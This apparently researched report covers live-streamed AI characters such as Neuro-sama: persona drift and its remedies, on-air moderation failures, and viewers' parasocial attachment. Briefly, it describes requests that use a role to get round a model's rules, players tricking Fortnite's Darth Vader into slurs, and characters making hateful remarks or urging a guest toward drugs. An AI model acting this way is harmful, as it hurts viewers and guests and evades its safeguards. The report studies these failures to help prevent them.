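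Newer models aren't always steadier. When Ding and colleagues extended their tests in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 moved furthest from its normal manner, by 1.2 points out of 3, while GPT-6 hardly moved and Claude Fable 5.1 fell between them. Two models from the same company can differ a lot, so even a routine upgrade calls for retesting.

None of these teams moved an established character from one model to another. The stored notes might help with continuity, because they contain samples of the old model's manner, but they would also pass on its mistakes. An operator who rents access to a model has to move when the supplier retires it, while one who runs a model with downloadable weights can keep the old version.

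### Comparing the remedies

The main remedies address different causes. None of the studies measured whether a character stayed entertaining, so the last column of this table is an estimate.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it doesn't fix | Likely cost in liveliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the instructions | Loss of influence during a show | Bad notes, a badly trained model | Overplayed traits and catchphrases |
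| Curating the memory | Accidents that return from show to show | Drift within a show | Fewer running jokes |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | A model that plays the part weakly | The next model, which needs its own training | A character that can't develop |
| Limiting activations | Sudden moves far from a chosen manner | Bad notes, a bad choice of manner | Blandness, if that manner is the ordinary assistant's |

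Repeating the instructions is the easiest remedy to try. Leins and colleagues found that repeating the full persona description slowed the decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. Reminding the model when it had visibly drifted worked no better overall than reminding it on a fixed schedule. The benefit wore off quickly, partly because each reminder applied to only one reply. A live character's software builds a new input for each reply, so it can include the persona near the end every time. However, Li and colleagues found that repeated instructions used up much of the available space and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test.

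In the most effective method that Leins and colleagues tried, a second model read the last four messages, compared the character's behavior with its behavior at the start of the conversation, and wrote two to four sentences saying what to correct. This slowed the decline by 87%. However, the second model worked from the same list of 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so its corrections could have improved the scores without making the character more consistent in other ways. The method also used the character's own first few messages as the target, so if a character is already off course when a show begins, the method would keep it off course. For a live show, the operator should instead take the target from past shows that they have approved. The second model can work in the background so that it doesn't delay the replies.

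A short interruption may also help. Ding and colleagues inserted a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens (words or parts of words) that reminded the model it was an AI assistant. The exchange restored nearly every model's normal manner. On some tests of output format, an exchange that didn't mention the persona worked equally well, so the interruption itself may account for part of the benefit.

To curate the memory, someone reads the new notes before the next show and deletes what doesn't belong. It is also sensible to keep persona facts, which only the operator may edit, apart from notes about recent events, which expire. Leins and colleagues mention a 2026 system by Deng and colleagues that separates memories in a similar way and made characters much more stable in long role-play. But an operator who deletes every accident will also delete good material. Neuro-sama once proposed to take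 over the world with swarms of drones, a remark that a cautious editor might well have deleted as an off-message threat. Its fans have called themselves "The Swarm" ever since, and when Ye and colleagues asked for the community's most important meme, 34% named it.

Fine-tuning builds the persona into the model. Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, with another model rewarding each line that fitted the persona so that the trained model would produce more like it. Consistency rose by 58.5% for an open-ended chat partner, 20.6% for a student and 37.6% for a patient, and it stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns. The researchers warn that the method may penalize justified changes of tone or opinion. A character trained this way might stay sarcastic when a guest starts to cry. If an operator instead rewards lines for the laughter they got, training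 will speed up the audience feedback loop rather than correct drift.

The fourth remedy adjusts the model's activations. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and had software raise any activity that fell below it. If the minimum is 5 and the model's activity measures 3, the software adds 2. When requests used a role to get around the model's rules, this "activation capping" cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. It requires access to the model's internals, which most suppliers don't sell.

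Capping is a more basic problem for a comic character because it holds the model near the ordinary assistant. In some of the models, irreverence and sarcasm were among the traits least like the assistant, and in one, comedian was among the least similar roles. An operator could instead try to find the direction for their own character. Lu and colleagues describe an earlier paper, *Persona Vectors* (2025), which finds such directions for single traits, such as a tendency to flatter, and uses them to detect changes caused by training. Using a direction to hold a whole comic persona in place would be a new experiment.

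Li and colleagues changed the model's internal workings in a different way. Their method, split-softmax, increases the instructions' share of attention by raising it to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half, for example, turns a share of 9% into 30%. When both methods reduced general knowledge by the same amount, split-softmax kept the model to its instructions at least as well as repeating them did, and it took up no extra space. It might suit a comic character better than capping, because it strengthens whatever persona the operator has written. Li and colleagues tested it only on an old model and on simple instructions.

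### A stable character can be harmful

A persona can be consistent without being good, so the choice of persona can matter as much as how firmly the model holds it. A character instructed to be cruel is perfectly consistent if it mocks lonely viewers at every show. Abdulhai and colleagues state that consistency is not a proxy for ethical behavior. Lu and colleagues' results support this, since the angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant persona, but a model playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

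An operator who finds a harmful trait should remove it, even though some fans fear that a big change would be "like a lobotomy". The operator should then measure later drift from the corrected persona. If the old persona remains the baseline, every future check will show the improvement as a fault, and someone may restore the old behavior.

### A monthly drift check

In a drift check, the operator gives the character a set of test prompts every month and counts how many answers are in character. The operator first writes the persona as statements that a stranger could check answers against, such as "teases Vedal but backs down when he is upset". The operator then builds a large pool of test prompts, mostly real chat messages, with fixed proportions of jokes, questions, insults and sad messages. Each month the operator draws 200 new prompts from this pool, because reusing the same 200 might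 lead the operator to adjust the character to suit the test.

The questions shouldn't go to the character during a show, since they would become part of its conversation and perhaps its memory. Ding and colleagues avoided this by copying the state of a session, asking the copy one question and then deleting the copy. An operator can do the same with the instructions, notes and recent chat from a real show.

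Suppose that 180 of 200 answers are in character in the first month and 164 of 200 in the second. The share has fallen from 90% to 82%, or by 8 points. Some of this could be luck, because a different draw of prompts would have given slightly different counts. The usual measure of that luck is the standard error:

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 200) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 6.8 points, so the 95% interval for the fall is about 1 to 15 points. The character has probably drifted, but the change could be trivial or serious.

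With 50 prompts a month, the same fall would be from 45 to 41. The standard error doubles to 6.9 points and the interval runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 22, so chance alone could explain the result. To detect a smaller fall, such as from 90% to 86%, an operator would need about 500 prompts a month.

The operator should compare each month with the launch month as well as with the previous one. A character that loses 2 points a month will pass every month-to-month comparison and still be 12 points worse after six months. Even if nothing changes, about one comparison in twenty will give a false alarm, with an interval that excludes zero.

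The scoring needs as much care as the arithmetic because raters often differ. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, human raters agreed only about 70% of the time on whether lines were consistent. When Ding and colleagues compared five judge models, the average change was up under some judges and down under others. Raters should therefore score old and new answers together, in random order and without knowing the dates. If a rater marks one in ten consistent answers as inconsistent, and one in ten inconsistent answers as consistent, a true fall of 8 points will look like 6.4.

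*SPASM* (2026) describes a method that needs no rater. It repeats fixed questions about a character's concerns, emotions and motivation, turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the distance from the original answer. The method is inexpensive, but it would also register a change when a new joke suits the character perfectly, so it works better as an early warning than as a way to judge a comedian.

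Each answer should get a second score for whether it was acceptable, regardless of what the persona allows. If an answer is in character but unacceptable, the persona needs to change.

If the fall in the score looks real, the operator can look for its cause by running the same 200 prompts on several copies of the character. The first copy gets only the instructions. The second also gets the stored notes, the third gets the notes and an hour of neutral conversation, and the fourth gets the notes and an hour of real chat. If the score first drops in the second copy, the notes are the likely cause. A first drop in the third suggests the length of the conversation is the cause, and a drop only in the fourth suggests the audience is. If even the first copy scores lower than it did at launch, the model or its instructions have changed, and the supplier probably made the change if the operator's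 own log doesn't show one.

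## Controlling what the character says on air

A character can pass every monthly drift check and still say one line that gets its channel suspended. The operator has weeks to respond to slow changes in the persona, but a live audience hears a bad line within seconds. In early 2023, Twitch suspended two AI shows within four weeks of each other, and their controls had failed in different ways.

### The Neuro-sama ban

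On December 28, 2022, nine days after Neuro-sama's relaunch, a viewer asked the character about the Holocaust. It replied, "I'm not sure if I believe it." Clips of the remark spread widely. Kotaku's *AI-Controlled VTuber Streams Games On Twitch, Denies Holocaust* (2023) reported that the character had also said women's rights didn't exist.

Vedal strengthened the character's output filters before Twitch acted, and he said they would now stop it from discussing the Holocaust. He told Kotaku that the character said such things because it tried to make witty remarks about whatever came up in chat. He was also selecting its training data by hand, and a team of chat moderators was checking everything it said.

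Twitch still suspended the channel for two weeks, starting on January 11, 2023. The only reason Vedal could give was "something about hateful conduct". Kotaku (2023) reported that day that he didn't know which line had caused the ban and that Twitch did not immediately comment. Anime News Network (2023) pointed out that Twitch's rules specifically prohibit Holocaust denial, so the usual explanation, that the character's remark about the Holocaust led to the ban, is probably right. The remark about women's rights might also have contributed, and new filters could not undo either remark.

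Vedal told fans that he would appeal and use the time for upgrades. The character was less foul-mouthed when it returned on January 25, though still eccentric. It isn't clear how much of the difference came from better filters and how much from changes to the model.

### The "Nothing, Forever" suspension

*Nothing, Forever*, a parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld* with AI-written dialogue, ran around the clock on Twitch. On February 5, 2023, its main character, Larry Feinberg, delivered a stand-up routine that described being transgender as a mental illness. That night, Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days, according to Gizmodo's *Twitch Kicks AI-Generated Seinfeld Show Off Air After Not-Jerry Makes Transphobic Remark*.

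The makers, Mismatch Media, blamed a backup model. The show normally ran on Davinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. When Davinci began to fail that Sunday, they switched to Curie, an older and less capable version, which wrote the routine. In their first statement, quoted in HOLO's *AI-Generated “Seinfeld” Show Banned on Twitch After Transphobic Standup Bit* (2023), they said they used OpenAI's content moderation tools. On Monday they corrected this, saying they had "mistakenly" believed they were using the tools, which had never been in place.

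Other accounts differ slightly. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the makers blamed the incident on Curie being unable to work with the moderation tools, and 404 Media's *‘This…Is Horrible’* describes a "fallback system" without moderation. Both imply that the switch removed a safeguard. The makers' correction is more believable because it is more specific and more embarrassing to them. If it is right, Davinci had been writing unchecked dialogue all along. The switch set off the incident, but the missing filter was the more serious fault, since Davinci might eventually have written something similar.

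A simple test can find this kind of fault. Before each show, someone sends a harmless phrase from the block list through the whole system and checks that the voice doesn't say it. The backup model needs the same test. If the filter stops responding during a show, the software should keep the character silent until the filter works again. Mismatch wanted to avoid an interruption, but an hour of a holding screen would have been a much shorter interruption than two weeks off the air.

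Before the show returned, Mismatch added OpenAI's moderation tool and tested whether the tool missed anything. It also planned to have a language model answer questions about the dialogue as a second check. In *The AI-powered Seinfeld spoof is set to return to Twitch*, Peters asked co-founder Skyler Hartle how the company could be sure the safeguards worked, and Hartle said there was "an inherent uncertainty" in generative AI. The show returned on March 8, according to Gizmodo's *AI Seinfeld Show ‘Nothing, Forever’ Gets Un-Cancelled*.

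### A more recent failure

Models have improved greatly since 2023, and an operator can now have one model check another's lines within moments. Even so, Epic Games, a much larger company, had a similar failure in May 2025 when it added a talking Darth Vader to its game *Fortnite*, using Google's Gemini model and ElevenLabs' voice technology. The character answered speech and typed messages from nearby players. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* reported that players immediately tricked it into saying slurs.

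Epic said it changed the software within 30 minutes, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. That is fast for a game update, but a character that speaks six lines a minute would say 180 lines in that time. A live show needs controls that work before the character speaks a line or within seconds afterward.

### Six places to step in

The controls below are in the order in which a line passes them. Each one misses something that another can catch.

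| Control | What it catches | What it misses | Effect on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting chat messages | Obvious baiting and abuse | Innocent questions that get bad answers; anything a guest says aloud | Almost none |
| Training and instructions | Whole subjects, including wordings nobody predicted | Occasional lapses, more often with some personas | None, or slightly slower replies if the instructions are long |
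| Output filter | Banned words and familiar kinds of harm | Lines that are harmful only in context | A short pause before speaking |
| Broadcast delay | Nothing by itself, but it gives a person time to act | Anything the person overlooks; harm to guests | Chat reactions arrive late |
| Mute button | Lines that need human judgment | The first words of a line | None until someone presses it |
| Review after the show | Patterns and near misses | The line itself, which the audience has heard | None |

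Message selection is where strict rules disrupt a show least. With about seventy messages to choose from for each reply, Neuro-sama's software could discard nine in ten and still have seven left. Discarding every message about genocide would have kept the Holocaust question from the model, and the audience would hardly have noticed. Paid messages need more care because the sender expects an answer, as do messages from people in distress, which should go to a human moderator.

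Strict selection of viewer messages would not have prevented the routine on *Nothing, Forever*, because viewers had no part in it. Peters reports that Mismatch had built an audience participation system but had not launched it. Someone trying to provoke a character can also spread a request over several messages that each look harmless, so the software should check recent messages together as well as one at a time.

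### Whether playing a role makes a model less safe

Training and instructions make a bad line less likely, but the persona may make it more likely. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (2026), Wei, Zhang and Tyson tested 16 services, such as character.ai, where people chat privately with invented characters. On each platform, they divided 5,000 questions among 100 popular characters, then did the same with 100 characters picked at random. The questions covered 16 kinds of harm, from toxic language to fraud, and another model judged the answers.

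On average, the characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models such as GPT-4o. The safest platform's rate of unsafe answers was about 39%, while every general-purpose model's was below 25%. The researchers chose difficult questions, so these figures don't mean that most of what a character says in ordinary conversation is unsafe.

The gap doesn't prove that role-play is the cause, because many platforms also retrain their models to stay in character and to allow sexual content, which may weaken the original safety training. Comparing characters on the same platform is more informative, because they probably share a model. Characters described as cruel, vain or corrupt gave unsafe answers about 13 percentage points more often than their platform's average, while humble, optimistic or diplomatic characters did so about 10 points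 less often. The persona probably matters a good deal, though some of the difference may come from related features, such as whether a character is allowed to produce adult content.

The unsafe answers also went beyond what a villain's role might call for. The typical platform gave unsafe answers to roughly 60% of questions about unfair portrayals of groups or about false beliefs, while general-purpose models almost never did. An operator who asks for a rude character may therefore also get a prejudiced or misinformed one.

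Popular characters were less safe than randomly selected ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. The researchers suggest that strict safety measures might make characters less appealing, which would give platforms a reason to avoid such measures. The operator of a live show has a similar incentive. However, the study used single questions in private chats, so it doesn't show how often a character with its own filters would fail on air.

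### What an output filter can recognize

The simplest filter checks each reply against a list of banned words. It is almost instant, but it would have allowed "I'm not sure if I believe it", which contains no offensive word. The line is offensive only as an answer to the viewer's question, so a filter has to read the viewer's message and the reply together. A language model can do this, but it is slower than a word list and adds a cost to every line.

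Vedal responded by blocking the Holocaust as a topic altogether. This is more reliable than having software judge each remark about it. It also stops the character from correctly answering sincere questions, but that is a reasonable limitation for a comedy show.

Checking a reply sentence by sentence can keep the filter from slowing the show. The voice reads the first sentence while the filter checks the second, so only the first check causes a pause. But the filter may approve an opening that becomes an insult when the next sentence follows it.

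Operators also choose whether to tell the audience when a line has been blocked. Neuro-sama says "filtered" in place of the blocked line, which is honest and has become part of the comedy. But anyone testing the limits then learns that they have found one. A bland substitute line would reveal less, but regular viewers would lose the joke.

Hu and Freeman classed 14.22% of the fan comments in their sample, or about 270, as being about moderation problems. Of the whole sample, 5.97% concerned difficulty controlling the character during a show, and 8.25% concerned difficulty improving its behavior in the long run. One commenter wrote that Neuro-sama "keeps bypassing" even hard-coded limits, and another that the filter worked worse as the character became more complex. Either could be right, but viewers can't see the software, and Vedal can switch individual filters off.

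The platform study is clearer evidence that filtering can be poor. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content gave unsafe answers to an average of 46% of the questions in that category. Such a failure would be especially serious for a character the operator presents as a child.

### Delays and mute buttons

A broadcast delay holds back the finished video for several seconds while someone listens to the show live. If the character says something terrible, that person cuts the sound before it reaches viewers. Radio and television stations have done this for decades. The ordinary lag of a livestream doesn't provide this protection, because the operator usually can't recall video that has already gone to the platform.

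The delay makes it harder for the character to banter with chat. At six lines a minute, a ten-second delay means viewers hear one line just as the character starts the next, and they still have to type their replies. This would hurt Neuro-sama's show more than a show whose viewers mainly watch. A shorter delay might be enough if the listener has no other task. The software can also show the listener each line as text before the voice reads it, which gives a small head start without delaying the video.

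Without a broadcast delay, a mute button can only cut a line short. The operator has to hear enough to recognize the problem before pressing the button, and a seven-word reply would be over by then. The button is still useful for stopping what the character says next, when viewers in the chat are laughing and asking for more.

Both controls depend on somebody paying attention. *Nothing, Forever* never stopped, and its makers admitted to 404 Media that they couldn't follow it. One of them, Hartle, said there was "no true keeping up with it" and described letting it wash over him.

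### Protecting guests

A broadcast delay doesn't protect a guest, who hears the character immediately. The commenter who saw Evil Neuro urge a guest to mix chicken with drugs complained that AI streamers were "egging on" their human partners by calling foolish acts "good content". Another of Hu and Freeman's commenters argued that Neuro-sama "has been maximized for content", so it was bound to encourage something dangerous eventually. The comments don't establish that any guest followed such a suggestion or came to harm.

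Lines that urge someone to take drugs, hurt themselves or try a risky stunt are hard to filter because their effect depends on who hears them. One guest may take a suggestion about drugs as an absurd joke, while another may be struggling with addiction. An operator can set the filter to block any such line directed at a real person in the conversation. This would also block some harmless jokes, but a character has plenty of other material.

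The guest also needs a private way to silence the character, such as a button or a message to the person watching the output. A guest who has to ask on air for the character to be silenced becomes part of the entertainment, and viewers in the chat may well cheer the character on.

Hu and Freeman propose a gentler control called a "seriousness level". The creator could gradually reduce the character's joking by speaking to it, with anything from a light reminder to a heavy warning. This could let the character drop a painful subject without a sudden silence. It is only a proposal so far, and it relies on the model responding correctly, so the operator would still need the mute button.

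### How rare failures add up

A character that speaks six lines a minute for three hours says 1,080 lines. Suppose that one line in 10,000 is a serious failure, bad enough to get the channel suspended or to hurt someone. No operator seems to have published a real rate, so this number is only an illustration. The chance of at least one serious failure in a show is then:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,080 ≈ 0.10, or 10%

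With 150 shows a year, the character speaks 162,000 lines, and about 16 of them are serious failures.

A filter that catches 95% of these reduces the expected number from 16.2 a year to 0.81. That sounds close to safe, but the chance of at least one failure getting through during the year is still high:

1 − (1 − 0.05/10,000)^162,000 ≈ 0.56, or 56%

The filter also blocks some harmless lines by mistake. If it blocks 0.5% of them, the show loses about five a night, or 810 a year. In the same year it blocks about 15 dangerous lines, so it blocks more than fifty harmless lines for every dangerous one. An operator who judged the filter by what it blocks on a normal night would think it was useless and might loosen it.

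A second filter could help if it made different mistakes from the first. If it caught 95% of what the first missed, the yearly chance of a failure would drop to about 4%. But two filters built on similar models will probably miss the same kinds of line. If the second caught only half of what the first missed, the chance would be about 33%. This is a good reason to have a person listening as well, since people and software tend to make different mistakes.

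These calculations assume that every line carries the same risk. Real failures probably cluster, for instance when a hostile crowd arrives or a filter breaks. Most shows would then be safer than average, and a few would be much worse.

Running time matters as much as the quality of the filter. A character that talked at this pace around the clock would speak about 3.15 million lines a year. Even with the 95% filter, it would have about 16 serious failures, as many as the three-hour show has with no filter. Ocho reported that N3on's post about his never-ending stream also said "going to bed now". If a language model was writing the lines and nobody else was on duty, no one could have muted it.

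### Reviewing the show afterward

A review after a failure can make the next one less likely, but it can't withdraw a line that has aired, and it may come too late to save the channel. In August 2023, an AI imitation of President Macron's voice made an offensive remark about a village's name on a French engineer's Twitch channel. Twitch suspended the channel immediately, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Voice Incident Leads to Platform Ban After Offensive Content* (2023).

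To review a show, the operator needs a log of each message the model received, its reply, the filter's decision and the software versions in use. The reviewer should read the blocked lines as well as the ones that got through. If the filter blocks five or six lines a show, reading them takes a few minutes and shows whether it is blocking the right ones.

A repair should cover more than the line that drew complaints. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) quoted an Epic post about a fix for Darth Vader's reply to a prompt about "carcinogens". If a fix covers only one reply, a player may get the same result by asking about something else. A reviewer can guard against this by writing a dozen variations of each prompt that caused a failure and testing them all on the repaired system.

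A few clean shows are weak evidence that the repair worked. When a reviewer finds no serious failures, a common rule of thumb estimates the 95% upper limit on the failure rate as 3 divided by the number of lines reviewed. After one clean show of 1,080 lines, the true rate could still be as high as one in 360. An operator needs 30,000 clean lines, or about 28 shows, to be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. At 150 shows a year, that takes almost ten weeks, and the count starts again whenever the operator significantly changes the model or the filter.

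## Judging how attached the audience has become

A character can go for months without a serious failure on air and still do harm if some viewers come to depend on it. An operator can't detect that dependence by reviewing the character's lines, because lines that seem harmless can encourage it too. Someone has to find out how viewers feel and behave when the show is off.

### From television performers to a character that answers

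Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl introduced the term "parasocial interaction" in 1956. *Why does Gen Z watch virtual streaming VTube anime videos with avatars* (Li, 2023) explains that they meant a one-sided relationship in which viewers treat a performer they have never met, or even a cartoon character, much as they would someone they know.

Later researchers limited "interaction" to what happens during a show and used "relationship" for the lasting bond, which matters more to an operator. A viewer with such a bond may feel unable to miss the show even if they no longer enjoy it much. Many writers still confuse the terms. Li, for example, defines parasocial interaction as a kind of relationship.

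In 2002 the psychologist David Giles divided parasocial interactions by the kind of figure involved. As Li describes the scheme, the first group is performers who address viewers directly, as when a VTuber reads out a username. The second is actors whom viewers confuse with a role, such as Carice van Houten, who received abuse online from people who hated a character she played in *Game of Thrones*. The third is cartoon or fictional figures with no counterpart in real life. A live AI character doesn't clearly belong to any one group, because it can call a viewer by name but has nobody behind the avatar. Viewers can still blame the wrong person. If the commenter's report of death threats against Vedal was right, somebody treated him much as those viewers treated van Houten.

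### What the survey measured

In the survey by Ye and colleagues, fans rated twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four were about thoughts, four about feelings and four about the wish to take part.

| Subject | Example, in shortened form | Share who agreed | Reliability of the four statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts | I often think about why the character says certain things, or how its system works | 56% | 0.69 |
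| Feelings | Watching makes me feel relaxed and comfortable | 98% | 0.71 |
| Taking part | I often feel the urge to ask the character a question or give my opinion | 69% | 0.76 |

The reliability figure is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a group of statements go together. If there are *k* statements and the average correlation between them is *r*, a standard version of the formula is:

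α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With four statements, an alpha of 0.69 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.36, and an alpha of 0.76 to about 0.44. Researchers often treat 0.7 as the minimum, so these scores are adequate but not impressive. Ye and colleagues give an overall reliability of 0.72, but this is the average of the three scores, not a test of all twelve statements together.

A scale can be reliable without measuring attachment. A programmer with no affection for Neuro-sama might often think about how its system works, so frequent thoughts about Neuro-sama don't necessarily indicate attachment. The finding that 99% of fans are fond of the character comes from responses to the statement "I like Neuro-sama as a 'streamer'", which few people in a fan group would reject. When nearly everyone agrees with a statement, researchers can't use the answers to distinguish a viewer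 who enjoys the show from one whose whole week depends on it.

Two other statements are more informative, because they describe feelings on the character's behalf. When people praised Neuro-sama for performing well, 94% of fans felt happy too, and over half felt a little sad or sympathetic when it had a technical fault or viewers tricked it. But these are also reactions to particular moments, and none of the twelve statements covers whether fans miss the character between shows, see less of their friends, or have tried and failed to watch less.

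### Whether people can bond with an AI streamer

In 2023 the journalist Cecilia D'Anastasio argued in Bloomberg News that AI streamers would not replace human ones. D'Anastasio reasoned that viewers form parasocial relationships with human streamers because those streamers are charismatic and relatable, and that Neuro-sama is neither. TechRadar's *I’ve spent months tracking AI personalities like Twitch streamer Neuro-sama* (2026) similarly suggests that many viewers come for the novelty or to spot glitches, and that AI characters are "easy to dip into and easy to abandon."

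This prediction was sensible when Neuro-sama was six months old, but it is less convincing now that the audience has grown for almost four years. Ten of the twelve fans whom Ye and colleagues interviewed had been watching for two years or more, which is longer than curiosity about a novelty usually lasts. According to TechRadar, parasocial bonds depend on perceived memory, growth, vulnerability and spontaneity, which are hard to fake. Neuro-sama's fans believe they see at least growth and spontaneity. The prediction may still be right about most AI characters, since few have had years of development by someone who appears on the show.

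In 2025, two evolutionary psychologists described emotional connections with Neuro-sama as a more extreme form of parasocial relationship than those with human streamers. They used this as a passing example in arguing that technology can satisfy a need for a while without solving the problem behind it. They did not measure anyone's attachment, and attachment to a program may be more unusual than attachment to a person without being stronger.

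Interviews with Neuro-sama fans suggest that the strength of their attachment varies a great deal. One fan told Ye and colleagues that liking the character was comparable to liking anime, comics and games. Another treated it like a real person because of its childlike manner. The researchers' interview categories also include feelings "stronger than for real people" and no emotional investment at all.

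Ye and colleagues argue that fans bond with the character while fully aware that it is artificial, and call this a "transparent parasocial relationship". Their survey supports this. They asked fans to tick every description that fitted their relationship with Neuro-sama, and 70% chose a virtual friend who provides companionship, while 72% chose a tech project. These add up to 142%, so at least 42% ticked both.

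This is the best supported of the three views, although it may be less of a break with older theory than the researchers suggest. They contrast it with the classic assumption that audiences relate to media characters as if they were real people. But people have long been fond of cartoon characters they knew somebody had drawn, and Giles's scheme already included such characters. The character's ability to reply to its audience is newer.

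### How often the character can answer

Because a streamer can reply, communication on a livestream goes both ways. Li points out that it is still lopsided, since viewers see and hear the streamer for hours while the streamer gets only a few lines of text from each of them. The logs collected by Ye and colleagues make it possible to estimate how lopsided it is for Neuro-sama:

550,628 messages / 20.62 hours ≈ 26,700 messages an hour

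A character that speaks six lines a minute, or 360 an hour, would answer about 1.3% of the messages if every line answered a different one. The real share must be lower, because the character also talks to Vedal and to guests.

Many messages are just laughter or memes that need no answer. If questions and commands make up 26% of the chat, they would come to about 6,900 an hour, and the character could answer about 5% of them. It could easily answer all of the roughly 41 paid messages.

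For most viewers, then, the relationship is nearly as one-sided as one with a television host. But a persistent viewer who sent ten messages at each of fifty shows could expect up to seven replies, if the software chose messages at random.

Those few replies could have a large effect. Li describes a 2021 experiment by Wulf and colleagues that varied how much a Twitch streamer responded to chat. Parasocial interaction was strongest when the streamer addressed viewers individually, rather than as a group or not at all. Li also cites older research in which lonely people were more likely to see their communication with media characters as mutual. A lonely viewer might take seven replies in a year as proof of a friendship, even though the software had picked those seven messages out of several million.

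### How the character comes to seem authentic

A viewer who never gets a reply can still become attached to the character, partly by watching how others treat it. Wu and Lingel argue that the machine, the developer and the audience together create the character's authenticity.

Vedal contributes by being open about the technology. On development streams he fixes the code in front of viewers, explains updates and takes suggestions. Viewers don't expect human behavior from the character, so a glitch can make it seem more genuine.

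The character produces emotional-sounding lines, and the audience decides what they mean. On one stream, Neuro-sama told Vedal that if he didn't listen, it wouldn't listen to him either. Viewers asked Vedal to let it talk to the chat, as though it were frustrated and wanted recognition. When it asked whether he loved it, the chat urged him to "say it back." Wu and Lingel conclude that the authenticity came from this exchange, not from any emotion in the program.

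Viewers also become attached to what the character might become. They debate whether AI should have rights and speculate about Neuro-sama's future abilities. One commenter in Hu and Freeman's sample reported that a single conversation led to several hours of philosophical discussion in three chats after the stream ended. That discussion may be better evidence of a lasting bond than any of the survey's twelve statements, because it happened while the character was offline.

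If this account is right, an operator influences attachment more than the character's lines alone would suggest. When Vedal answers a question about love, thousands of viewers learn from him how seriously to take it. The crowd can also strengthen feelings that a single viewer might have dismissed. At a birthday stream for Evil Neuro, many viewers felt that the character was getting less than its twin. According to Ye and colleagues, this shared sympathy turned some of them into protectors. One said that from then on they were "a firm member of the swarm."

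But Wu and Lingel studied how a community talks, and people may join in for fun. A viewer who types "say it back" may be moved, or may just want to see Vedal embarrassed.

### Why the figures don't describe the whole audience

The survey mostly reached committed fans, so its percentages probably overstate attachment in the audience as a whole. For example, if committed fans make up 10% of the audience, and 70% of them but only 10% of everyone else regard the character as a friend, the figure for the whole audience would be 16%. Nobody has published the numbers needed for a real estimate.

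The comments about emotional damage have the opposite problem, because they come from people who worried enough to write. Hu and Freeman put 9.25% of their sample, about 175 comments, in this category. Some are about viewers who invest real feelings in something that can't return them. One commenter complained that causing sadness was "just another giggle haha moment" to the AI streamers. Others, such as the comment about Evil Neuro and drugs, concern a guest's safety rather than a viewer's attachment, so not every comment in the category is a report of unhealthy attachment.

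Operators can't use either source to identify the viewers they should worry about most. If one fan in a hundred were seriously dependent, a survey of 334 people would include three or four of them, and their answers would barely change the averages.

### What studies of companion chatbots add

Researchers have studied loneliness and dependence more directly among users of companion chatbots, but their results conflict. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a test of whether language models reinforce parasocial behavior, reviews this work. Several studies found that users of AI companions were lonelier on average and that some became more emotionally dependent. Others found that chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as contact with a human.

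Both results could be right if they concern different periods or different people. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reports that a companion can relieve loneliness in the moment, because it is available and makes users feel heard. Heavy, dependent use can also displace human contact and make loneliness worse, particularly for people who already had little support. Such a person could feel better after each conversation but become lonelier over the year.

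*Living with AI Companions* (2026) supports this explanation. It finds that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, and that less interaction with other people accounts for the link. This doesn't establish that the companionship is the cause, since people who are already withdrawing from others may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a sample of chatbot users who were markedly lonelier than comparable students, but their loneliness could have either led to their chatbot use or resulted from it.

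A randomized trial avoids this problem because chance decides who uses the chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for 21 days, and checked every day that they had done it. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

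That result is good evidence against the idea that AI companions are addictive for almost anyone who tries them, but weaker evidence about a vulnerable minority. If about half the participants used Replika and 5% of those became dependent, only four or five people would be affected, too few for a reliable finding. The participants also used the chatbot because the researchers asked them to, whereas Neuro-sama's fans chose the show and many have watched it for years.

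### How far a private chat resembles a crowd

Self-disclosure probably contributes less to dependence on a stream than it does with companion chatbots. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) explains that users see a companion as nonjudgmental, and its affirming replies encourage them to reveal more about themselves. This strengthens the relationship and makes them rely on it more. A viewer who confesses something in Neuro-sama's chat does so in front of thousands of people, will probably get no reply, and may be teased if they do get one.

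A character that runs for two or three hours at a time is also less available than a private chatbot, which can answer at any hour. A never-ending stream like the one N3on advertised would remove this limit, but it still wouldn't give each viewer a private conversation.

The risk that viewers will spend less time with other people is more similar to the risk with a private chatbot. Three hours a day with either one leaves three fewer hours for friends. But some stream viewers also talk to other fans, which a private chatbot doesn't let them do. Whether this makes up for the lost time probably depends on whether the fans become friends or only exchange memes.

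A crowd may also create a kind of dependence that the chatbot studies can't detect. A fan who has lost interest in the character may still find it hard to leave because all their friends are fans. One interviewee told Ye and colleagues that they describe themselves to offline friends as a loyal supporter of the "Swarm Queen" Neuro-sama. For someone like that, giving up the show could mean giving up part of their social identity.

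The chatbot studies are therefore a good reason to look for a dependent minority among a live character's viewers, but a poor basis for estimating its size or assuming that the typical fan is worse off.

### What viewers gain

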